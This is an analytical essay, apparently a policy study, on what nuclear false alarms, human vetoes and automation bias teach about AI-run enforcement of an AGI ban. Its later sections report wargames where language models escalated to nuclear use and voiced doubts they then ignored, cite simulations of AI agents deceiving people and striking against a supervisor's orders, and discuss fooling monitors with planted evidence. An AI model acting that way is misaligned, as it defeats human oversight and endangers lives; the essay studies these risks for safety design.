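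A historian could study hundreds of alarms from quiet periods, correctly find that none came close to causing a war, and still miss most of the danger. But Perrow's theory doesn't give the probability of a disaster and is compatible with decades without one. The history therefore supports Tertrais's doubts about many of the stories more than it supports confidence that the controls would work in a severe crisis.

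### The Soviet design target and what tests could verify

The Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision, according to an interview that Khromov gave Podvig in 2002. They also studied questions such as how many people should take part in a decision. American weapon designers, too, examined the "acceptable" probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, in a 1957 Sandia laboratory report described in an article from the Federation of American Scientists.

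A target like this can be useful to a designer even if nobody can confirm that the finished system meets it. If it meant, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of an unauthorised launch each year, confirming it by observation alone at 95 per cent confidence would take about three million years without such a launch.

Engineers would test each part separately and multiply the failure rates. If a launch requires three locks to fail, and each fails one time in 100, the combined probability is one in a million. About 300 successful tests of each lock would support the one-in-100 figure. But if one attempt in 10,000 involves something that defeats all three locks, such as an insider who knows every code, the true probability is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. All 900 tests could succeed without revealing this, because each test covers only one lock.

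An AI enforcement system would be easier to test in some respects. It would make 3.65 million checks a year, so operators could run it with enforcement turned off and learn within about ten months whether its false-alarm rate was as low as one in a million. They could also test the detection rate with staged violations. If the system caught 29 in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least 90 per cent of similar violations.

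Mistakes shared by both sensors would be much harder to measure. To show that the second sensor wrongly confirms no more than 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms, the operators would need about 300 false alarms without a single wrongful confirmation. At 3.65 false alarms a year, this would take 82 years. Making the first sensor much more sensitive, with the cut-off that produces 380 false alarms a year, would shorten the trial to about nine months, but investigators would have to determine whether each alarm was false.

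Even that trial would cover only the mistakes that occurred during it. Most of the extra false alarms would come from mildly odd sites, and their causes might differ from those of the rare, convincing false alarms. The trial would also reveal little about deliberate deception, because a government that wanted to shut down a rival's laboratory could plant false evidence for both sensors and would have good reason to wait until the trial was over.

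## What a human able to refuse contributes

A person who reviews an alarm can catch a mistake that every sensor misses, such as a mislaid permit. But the reviewer can also approve a false alarm or dismiss a real one, and a violator may benefit from the time the review takes. Adding a person therefore doesn't automatically make an enforcement system safer.

"Human in the loop" can refer to several powers. An officer can judge a warning to be false, as Petrov did in 1983, and leave the decision to others. Someone whose consent the system requires can decline to authorise force. A subordinate who receives a valid order can disobey it. The evidence that people use these powers well is fairly good for judging warnings, disputed for withholding consent, and very thin for disobedience.

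### A false order to about thirty Soviet command centres

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet land-based missile forces, from the central command post down to individual divisions. Podvig, who takes the account from a book by Yarynich, writes that only one division put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure.

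This evidence is unusually useful because so many crews received the same false message. However, it isn't clear how many of them decided independently that it was false, since the staff of one missile army might have told all its divisions to ignore the order. The crews also did not think they were disobeying, because they had decided that nobody had given the order, so we can't infer how they would have treated a launch order they believed was genuine.

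Whether one obedient centre in thirty is reassuring depends on how many must obey to cause a disaster. If each of thirty centres independently had a 1-in-30 chance of obeying a false order, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one obeyed. A division that obeyed a false alert order would be at higher readiness for a while, whereas one that obeyed a false launch order could start a nuclear war.

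Podvig thinks unreliable equipment helped make Soviet operators sceptical. A more reliable monitor would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators would have less reason to question the ones that remained.

### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, is the main witness to how its crew came close to firing a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962. In an account that appeared in a Russian book in 2002, he recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper after hours of explosions around the hull and ordered the torpedo made ready. He said Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer, controlled his anger, and decided to surface. In the familiar version of the story, Arkhipov alone voted against firing, but Orlov described a conversation with no vote and did not say that the political officer wanted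 to fire.

Even this milder version is disputed. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov said at a conference in 1997 that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, fired close by and blinded the officers on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could easily have taken this for an attack. In *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy concludes that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, and that Arkhipov stopped him after noticing an American ship signalling an apology.

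The rules for using the torpedo are uncertain too. Formally, the crew needed an order from Moscow, but the submarine commanders later remembered vaguer instructions from before they sailed. If the order was necessary, Savitsky would have been breaking the rules by firing, and Arkhipov would have been helping to enforce them.

The accounts agree on enough to show that Arkhipov was well placed to argue with the captain, Savitsky. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, held the same rank as Savitsky, and had lived through a serious reactor accident on another submarine the year before. He seems to have succeeded by persuading a colleague rather than disobeying a superior. But this is only one case, and nobody had chosen him to restrain the captain.

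To prevent such a misunderstanding, the Americans had told Moscow that they would drop small explosive charges as a signal for submarines to surface. The message apparently never reached the crews, much as Norway's notice about its research rocket later failed to reach Russian radar operators.

### Why armed forces try to prevent refusal

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an American rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and a board later recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the president's order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

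Hering lost his career for asking about a safeguard, not for refusing an order, and other officers could see what had happened to him. A force that removes people who ask this question will end up with crews unlikely to raise it during a crisis.

The Air Force still had a serious case. If an enemy expects launch crews to hesitate, a threat to retaliate is less credible. A junior officer also cannot reliably judge the president's sanity in a few minutes. Above all, officers who can refuse to launch can take control of nuclear weapons away from an elected government, just as officers who can launch without permission can. An officer who blocks a lawful order because of a personal theory about the president may not make the system safer.

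The launch system limits what a refusal can achieve. A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, each with a crew of two. Blair explained that two crews are enough to launch all 50 missiles, so three could refuse without stopping the launch. If each crew independently had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the four refusals needed to prevent a launch would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. This arrangement lets the force survive the loss of several centres and makes it harder for a rogue crew to launch alone, but it also means that one crew's refusal on grounds of conscience would rarely change the outcome.

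American officers have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubts about the legality of a nuclear order, he would say he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. A president could presumably replace a reluctant commander, but that would take some time.

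Very little evidence exists about real disobedience under these conditions. John Bordne, who served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, claimed decades later that his crew's captain had refused an apparently valid launch order during the Cuban crisis. Other veterans of the unit deny this. Because there is no accepted case of a crew refusing a valid nuclear launch order, it would be unwise to count disobedience as one of a system's main protections.

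### Operators who believed the machine

People often fail to use powers they clearly have. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated aircraft. Some also had a computer aid, which they knew could be wrong, while the instruments were always right. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

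Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. Most later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it.

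Experience helps people resist wrong advice from a machine, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, all the doctors, who were based in Pakistan, had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those who saw only correct advice.

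A little knowledge of AI may even make people more likely to rely on it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, but the result is a reason to doubt that a short course would be enough to keep an enforcement official from relying too much on AI.

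The same problem has killed people in war. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they also had no link to the wider picture of the airspace.

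The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their training and the missing data made that unlikely.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's destruction. When the computers showed an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The system was still in automatic firing mode, so it launched without anyone deciding to fire.

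A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected. But in Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and more than 40,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate would matter.

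People don't always do better when they distrust their machines. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes only by being right when the machine is wrong, which may rarely happen in some systems.

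### When a review is worth its cost

A reviewer's value depends on how review compares with acting on every alarm. As before, *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the harm of acting against an innocent site, and *B* the harm averted by acting against a guilty one. The reviewer rejects a share *r* of false alarms and a share *m* of real ones. When the reviewer approves action, the delay from review reduces the benefit by a share *d*.

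Acting on every alarm has an average value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. With a reviewer, a share (1 − *m*) of real alarms leads to action, each worth (1 − *d*)*B*, and a share (1 − *r*) of false alarms still does harm. The average value is then *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*. Subtracting the first value from the second gives:

Gain from review = (1 − *p*)*rC* − *p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*]*B*

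The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents by rejecting false alarms, and the second is the benefit lost when the reviewer wrongly rejects real alarms or delays the response to them.

Suppose that 67 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of two sensors that sometimes share a mistake. A human reviewer rejects 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones, and the delay loses 5 per cent of the benefit of acting on a real alarm. If *C* is the harm from a wrongful shutdown, review gains about 0.20*C* per alarm when a missed violation is equally bad, but loses 0.67*C* when it is ten times as bad. Review breaks even when a missed violation is about three times as bad as a wrongful shutdown.

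That is a real argument for autonomous enforcement, but a designer can change most of these numbers:

| Arrangement | Gain if *B* = *C* | Gain if *B* = 10*C* |
|---|---|---|
| Review as described | +0.20*C* | −0.67*C* |
| An automatic pause reduces the loss from delay to 1% | +0.22*C* | −0.43*C* |
| The same pause, and inspections recover 90% of the benefit after a wrongful rejection | +0.28*C* | +0.17*C* |
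| The same pause, and the reviewer rejects only obvious errors (*r* = 0.6, *m* = 0.01) | +0.18*C* | +0.06*C* |
| No pause, and the reviewer approves everything | −0.03*C* | −0.34*C* |

The largest improvement comes from making a wrongful rejection less final. If inspectors still go in after a reviewer blocks an attack, a real violator gets only a short reprieve. The table leaves out the burden of inspections and of pausing innocent work, so it makes these arrangements look somewhat better than they are.

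A reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer, because the review still adds delay but stops no false alarms. Automation bias could bring a real official much closer to approving everything. If officials rejected only 35 per cent of false alarms, like the students with the computer aid, and nothing else changed, the gain when *B* = *C* would fall from 0.20*C* to about 0.02*C*.

Review is most valuable when alarms are usually false. The reviewer described above is worth having for the single sensor, whose alarms are real only 2.4 per cent of the time, unless a missed violation is more than about 250 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. Someone who fears extinction may well think it is that bad, though *C* should include the risk that mistakes drive governments out of the agreement.

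These calculations treat *r* and *m* as known. An agency could estimate them only by giving its reviewers a mix of staged violations and false alarms, but the reviewers might behave differently when they believed an alarm was real.

### What makes a veto effective

A human veto is useful only if the person has evidence that does not come through the monitoring system. In June 1980, American officers had satellite feeds that gave them reason to doubt the missile attack shown on their screens. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had little besides the computer's classification of the aircraft.

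The person also needs enough time to use the evidence. The Patriot crew had a minute, which was long enough to press a button but not to discover what was wrong. An enforcement agency could time its officials in exercises to find out how long a careful review takes, and then set the length of the pause accordingly. If the agency chose the deadline first and told officials to be careful within it, they would probably learn to approve without a careful review.

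The person who refuses needs enough authority that others cannot treat the refusal as mere advice. Arkhipov could argue with Savitsky as an equal, whereas a single Minuteman crew could not stop its squadron from launching. Under a ban on AGI, an official's refusal might block the use of force for 24 hours. A more senior person could then overrule it, but would have to sign a statement explaining why. This would preserve political control while preventing a minister from getting around a refusal by calling the next official on the list.

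Officials who refuse also need protection from punishment. Hering lost his career, and Petrov received a reprimand after being right. The incentives could be even more lopsided under a ban, since an official's decision to let a dangerous project continue would become widely known, while a wrongful shutdown might end in a confidential settlement. An official mainly concerned with keeping the job would approve almost every shutdown. But complete immunity would be a mistake, because the pilots who felt accountable checked more carefully. The agency should ask officials to record their reasons, and judge them by whether those reasons were sensible given the evidence available at the time.

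Finally, the system should not do anything irreversible just because the person is silent. The officer in the F/A-18 case never chose to fire. If the system may act unless someone objects, an attacker could cause a wrongful strike by planting false evidence and cutting the official's telephone line. If the system needs approval, a violator could cut the line to prevent enforcement. The least bad default is probably a short, reversible pause, followed by a call to a second official somewhere else.

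### Whether an AI could do the refusing

An AI reviewer would have some advantages over a human one. It could read all the evidence in seconds, would not fear for its career, and would be equally alert at any hour. It could also have the power to block an action but not to authorise one. However, it is unclear whether it would refuse when it should.

The most detailed recent evidence on how language models handle a nuclear crisis is discouraging. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive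 one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The models chose from options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described without numbers. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

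All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme. Claude never reached it, though it threatened a strategic strike in 64 per cent of its games.

The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to a reviewer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that refuses reliably in tests without time pressure might not do so in the last minutes of a crisis.

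The models could also describe a risk without acting on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. So an agency that asked an AI reviewer to list its doubts would learn little about whether the reviewer would refuse.

Payne cites earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

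None of this evidence directly measures how well an AI would check an alarm. Payne's models were playing to win as national leaders, and the games had no human players for comparison. A reviewer has the narrower task of deciding whether the evidence supports an action that someone else has proposed. A more relevant experiment would give models both real and fabricated violations, vary the deadline and the pressure to approve, and measure *r* and *m*.

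The political objection to such research is that leaders will never delegate nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. It adds that an AI would have no data on fighting nuclear wars to learn from, and that opponents could manipulate its inputs. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. The essay wrongly describes Payne's result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, but the essay's main argument doesn't depend on it.

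This is a good reason not to treat the simulations as forecasts of a machine launching missiles. But AI Frontiers goes too far in suggesting that leaders would never have considered automation. Perimeter's original plan included an automatic launch, and Belyakov, a senior Soviet official, was still pressing for a fully automated system in 1985. AI Frontiers is more persuasive about the indirect dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons that shorten the time for a decision and false information that misleads the people making it, both of which would weaken a human veto even if a human still held it.

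An AI reviewer could be a useful addition if it can only block an action, because mistakenly approving one would then leave the decision unchanged. It should not share a model, training data or inputs with the monitor, or the same flaw could cause both to err. It would also add wrongful rejections, and a violator might learn to trigger them with carefully prepared evidence. Its refusal should therefore send the case to a person for closer review rather than reject the action outright.

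### What governments have promised

Governments' promises about human control of nuclear weapons differ in which steps they cover. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This does not cover the warning and analysis that lead to the decision. France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used similar language.

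Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that positive human actions are required to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but not an AI system reporting to the president that an attack is under way.

The most specific international text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, December 2025). The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also named automation bias among its concerns and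 put the resolution's subject on its 2026 agenda. Resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United Nations reported a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a vote of 115 to 8 in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

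France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised human control in their own words, so their votes against the resolution don't mean they reject human control. But they have declined to let the Assembly define the promise or ask for reports on how they keep it. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar call for human control at the treaty's first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

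*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states and outside organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first general discussion of military AI under UN auspices. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in a later debate in the disarmament committee, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, while the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence.

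It is hard to tell what the promises mean in practice, partly because "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control" could describe quite different arrangements. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, looking for the points at which each country might be applying any of these standards. Official policy was unclear, so the institute had to rely partly on technical journals, media and industry reports.

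None of the commitments quoted here gives anyone a right to refuse. A president could follow an AI's recommendation after 30 seconds, and every crew could obey, without violating the Chinese–American wording. An AGI ban would need more exact wording. It could name the official who must approve each kind of action, guarantee a minimum time for review, specify the independent evidence the official must see, and state what happens if nobody answers.

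## Where the nuclear cases fit AI enforcement and where they do not

In both nuclear warning and the enforcement of a ban on AGI, machines watch for a rare event, missing it could be catastrophic, and using force by mistake could start a war. But the enforcers of a ban would usually have weaker evidence than a missile warning officer, far more time, and gentler ways to stop what they found.

### Inferring a violation from indirect evidence

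A missile launch happens at a particular time and place. It gives off heat, and the missile then follows a path that radar can track. Even when officers could not explain an alarm, they learned within about half an hour (23 minutes in Petrov's case) whether it was real, because any warheads would have arrived by then.

An alarm about a secret AGI project would take longer to confirm or rule out than a missile alarm. If an agency suspected a hidden training run and nothing happened for six months, the project might not exist, or it might still be running. American intelligence estimates of the 1950s may be a closer precedent than Petrov's satellite alarm, because errors in such estimates can last for years. According to AI Frontiers, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

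Some of the evidence would be physical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that advanced AI needs large clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, analysts can find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment and estimate their capacity fairly closely. But the images don't show what the chips are computing.

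Nuclear inspectors have been able to tell a banned weapon from a permitted one by physical measurement, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. They say its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

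The enforcers would also need a definition of what they were looking for. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on "whatever could cause extinction" is useless, because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. Nuclear controls instead use measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The lawyer expects policymakers to settle for a limit on computing power, and companies to find ways around it. They might split one large job into several small ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect this.

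A machine can measure compliance with the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But the draft also restricts research, and MIRI's team admits that it does not yet have a good operational definition of the research it wants to forbid. The team cites an early analysis in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. An enforcement system could therefore count chips quite accurately and still have to guess whether a small team was doing forbidden research.

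### How long the enforcers would have

The enforcers' deadline is the point after which nobody can stop the project. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the whole interval between detection and that point, but works from 2025 and 2026 estimate parts of it. Depending on the assumptions, the enforcers might have more than ten years or only a few days.

The longest estimates are for secret projects. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, the group expects about 1.5 per cent of existing chips to escape. A secret project using them would need more than a decade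 to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would both stay hidden and move fast enough at less than 10 per cent in this scenario. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that the people who wrote the plan see a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

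Guesses about the number of hidden chips also vary widely. A member of MIRI's team suggests that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about 69 hours, and 500,000 would pass it in less than an hour and a half. Passing the limit would not create a superintelligence, since DeepSeek-R1 has already passed it. But an alarm about one forbidden training run could leave far less time to respond than an alarm about a whole project.

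A country might also leave the agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. A country without a suitable data centre would need roughly that long before it could start training, while a country that already had one could expel the inspectors and start the same day.

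The shortest estimates assume that AI is already doing much of the research. Astral Codex Ten describes a fast case in which the world goes from basically normal to superintelligent control in a year or two. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a mathematical version. Gan, an economist, measures capability, *F*, from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI makes research more productive:

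Rate of progress = *θ* × 10<sup>*F*</sup> × √(computing power used for research)

The constant *θ* is chosen so that the journey from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. Solving the equation gives the number of months a project needs to reach any level:

*t* = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>[1 + 2.03 × (1 − 10<sup>−*F*</sup>)]

Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, so the time left depends heavily on when the monitor notices:

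| Capability when the monitor detects the project | Time left before AI surpasses all human scientists |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 1 month |
| 0.9 | 10 days |

Officials would have less than an hour only if the monitor missed the project until *F* was above about 0.9995.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project. People might also lose control before or after the end of the scale. An AI system might copy itself out of the building well before it surpassed every scientist, or people might still be able to switch it off for some time afterwards. A hidden project with few chips would probably move much more slowly than one at full speed.

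Even so, ten days is almost 500 times as long as the flight of an intercontinental missile. The half-hour deadline of launch on warning is therefore a poor guide to the time available for stopping an AGI project, though it may be reasonable for a narrower emergency, such as an operator copying a finished model to a hidden site.

### What the enforcers could undo

American commanders could reverse the precautions they took in 1979 and 1980, such as starting bombers' engines, but those precautions would not have stopped a missile. The enforcers of a ban would be in a better position, because suspending a training run stops it and can be reversed. If the alarm was false, the operator could restart from the last saved copy and would lose a few hours of work.

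Destroying the data centre would stop the run too. Its owners might need a year to rebuild it, and nobody could bring back the people killed inside. The attack could also start a war.

Suspension is possible only if the enforcers control a switch. A registered data centre could have one, but a secret data centre would not. To stop a secret project, the enforcers would have to persuade its government, break into its computers or attack the building. Suspension, the gentlest remedy, is therefore available mainly against operators who have agreed to it.

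MIRI's team expects that leaders who feared extinction would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused monitoring, even if that country would see this as a reason for military retaliation. The threat might well persuade governments to accept inspectors. If it failed and the coalition carried it out, destroying the infrastructure would be much closer to a missile launch than to a suspension.

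Even at a registered site, suspension cannot recall a model that somebody has already copied, and it could do lasting harm if the same chips were running a hospital's systems.

### Acting before the harm

Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, and even launch on warning waits for missiles in the air. But the enforcers of an AGI ban would have to act before anyone finished building the dangerous system. The closest military equivalent is a preventive attack, which Karl Mueller discusses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. States have carried out or considered such attacks against countries developing nuclear weapons.

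Retaliation cannot save the people an attack has already killed, and it is mainly useful as a threat beforehand. Stopping a real AGI project might save everyone, so the enforcers would have a much better reason to act than Perimeter's operators. However, they would have much weaker evidence that action was necessary.

The enforcers would also find it hard to show afterwards that they had been right. Nobody would doubt that a nuclear attack had happened. But if the enforcers stopped a training run halfway, its owners could insist that the finished model would have been harmless, and nobody could settle the matter without finishing the run. Other governments would have to judge the action by the evidence available at the time. A named official who could explain that evidence would probably convince them more than a machine's suspicion score would.

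Mueller also argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress matter more for stability than the progress itself. A monitor that can only detect violations could therefore still cause harm. If it wrongly reported that a rival was weeks from AGI, a frightened government might order an attack.

### Targets that hide, frame a rival or threaten to retaliate

Most of the nuclear false alarms began with accidents, such as sunlight on clouds, a failed chip or a notice that didn't reach the right people. Enforcers of an AGI ban would also face people trying to deceive them.

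A violator might hide chips in a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling, or move the project to a country outside the agreement. MIRI's team thinks a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could still deter or detect such projects. That is plausible for large projects, which need thousands of specialised chips, but much less plausible for research that needs only a few.

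A government could also plant evidence to make the enforcers attack a rival's laboratory. Faking a nuclear attack well enough to fool both satellites and radars would be very difficult, and success might start a war that destroyed the faker too. Faking signs of a training run would probably be easier, and could remove a competitor at little risk. An autonomous system would be an attractive target for this trick because no official would be involved who might become suspicious.

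The target of an enforcement action might not know who was responsible. Mueller notes that a large missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert. If a Chinese data centre suddenly lost power, its operators might not be able to tell whether the enforcement system had acted, an American intelligence agency had attacked, or a transformer had failed. The enforcers should therefore announce every suspension immediately to someone who can pass the news on. Norway gave notice of its rocket launch in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew.

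Automatic nuclear retaliation would be the most dangerous form of protection. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what nuclear states might do if a rival's AGI seemed about to neutralise their arsenals. A state could give launch authority to more people, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could set its missiles to launch automatically unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it lay, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter attacks. Goldstein and Salib call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous because they would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

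Missiles that launch unless someone cancels them resemble the original plan for Perimeter, which the Soviet Union apparently never deployed. If the link carrying the cancelling signal broke, they could launch in peacetime. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss the enforcement of a ban, but a state that feared attacks on its data centres might use such missiles to protect them. If an enforcement system then shut down part of that country's network to isolate a data centre, it might also block the cancelling signal, which could start a nuclear war even though both systems had worked as designed.

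It is far from certain that AGI would endanger nuclear arsenals. Goldstein and Salib point out that submarines are hard to find and that the weapons are not connected to networks. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. He argues that an attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably.

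If Fearon is right, nuclear states have little reason to adopt automatic retaliation. But he also argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion over something important enough by threatening to use its weapons. If its leaders considered their AI project that important, the enforcers might be unable to stop it by force at an acceptable risk.

### A machine that interprets its instructions

Perimeter had so few conditions that an engineer could write down every combination that allowed the reserve post to act. An AI system instructed to prevent forbidden AGI research would have to work out what its instructions covered, and it might include a university course, a new chip design, or an official trying to switch it off.

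*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites recent simulations in which AI agents deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. These simulations don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way, but they are a good reason not to make written instructions the only limit on what an enforcement system can do.

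Limits built into the equipment would be more reliable. The system might control only a switch that could suspend one data centre for 24 hours. If it misread its instructions, the worst it could do directly is suspend the wrong data centre.

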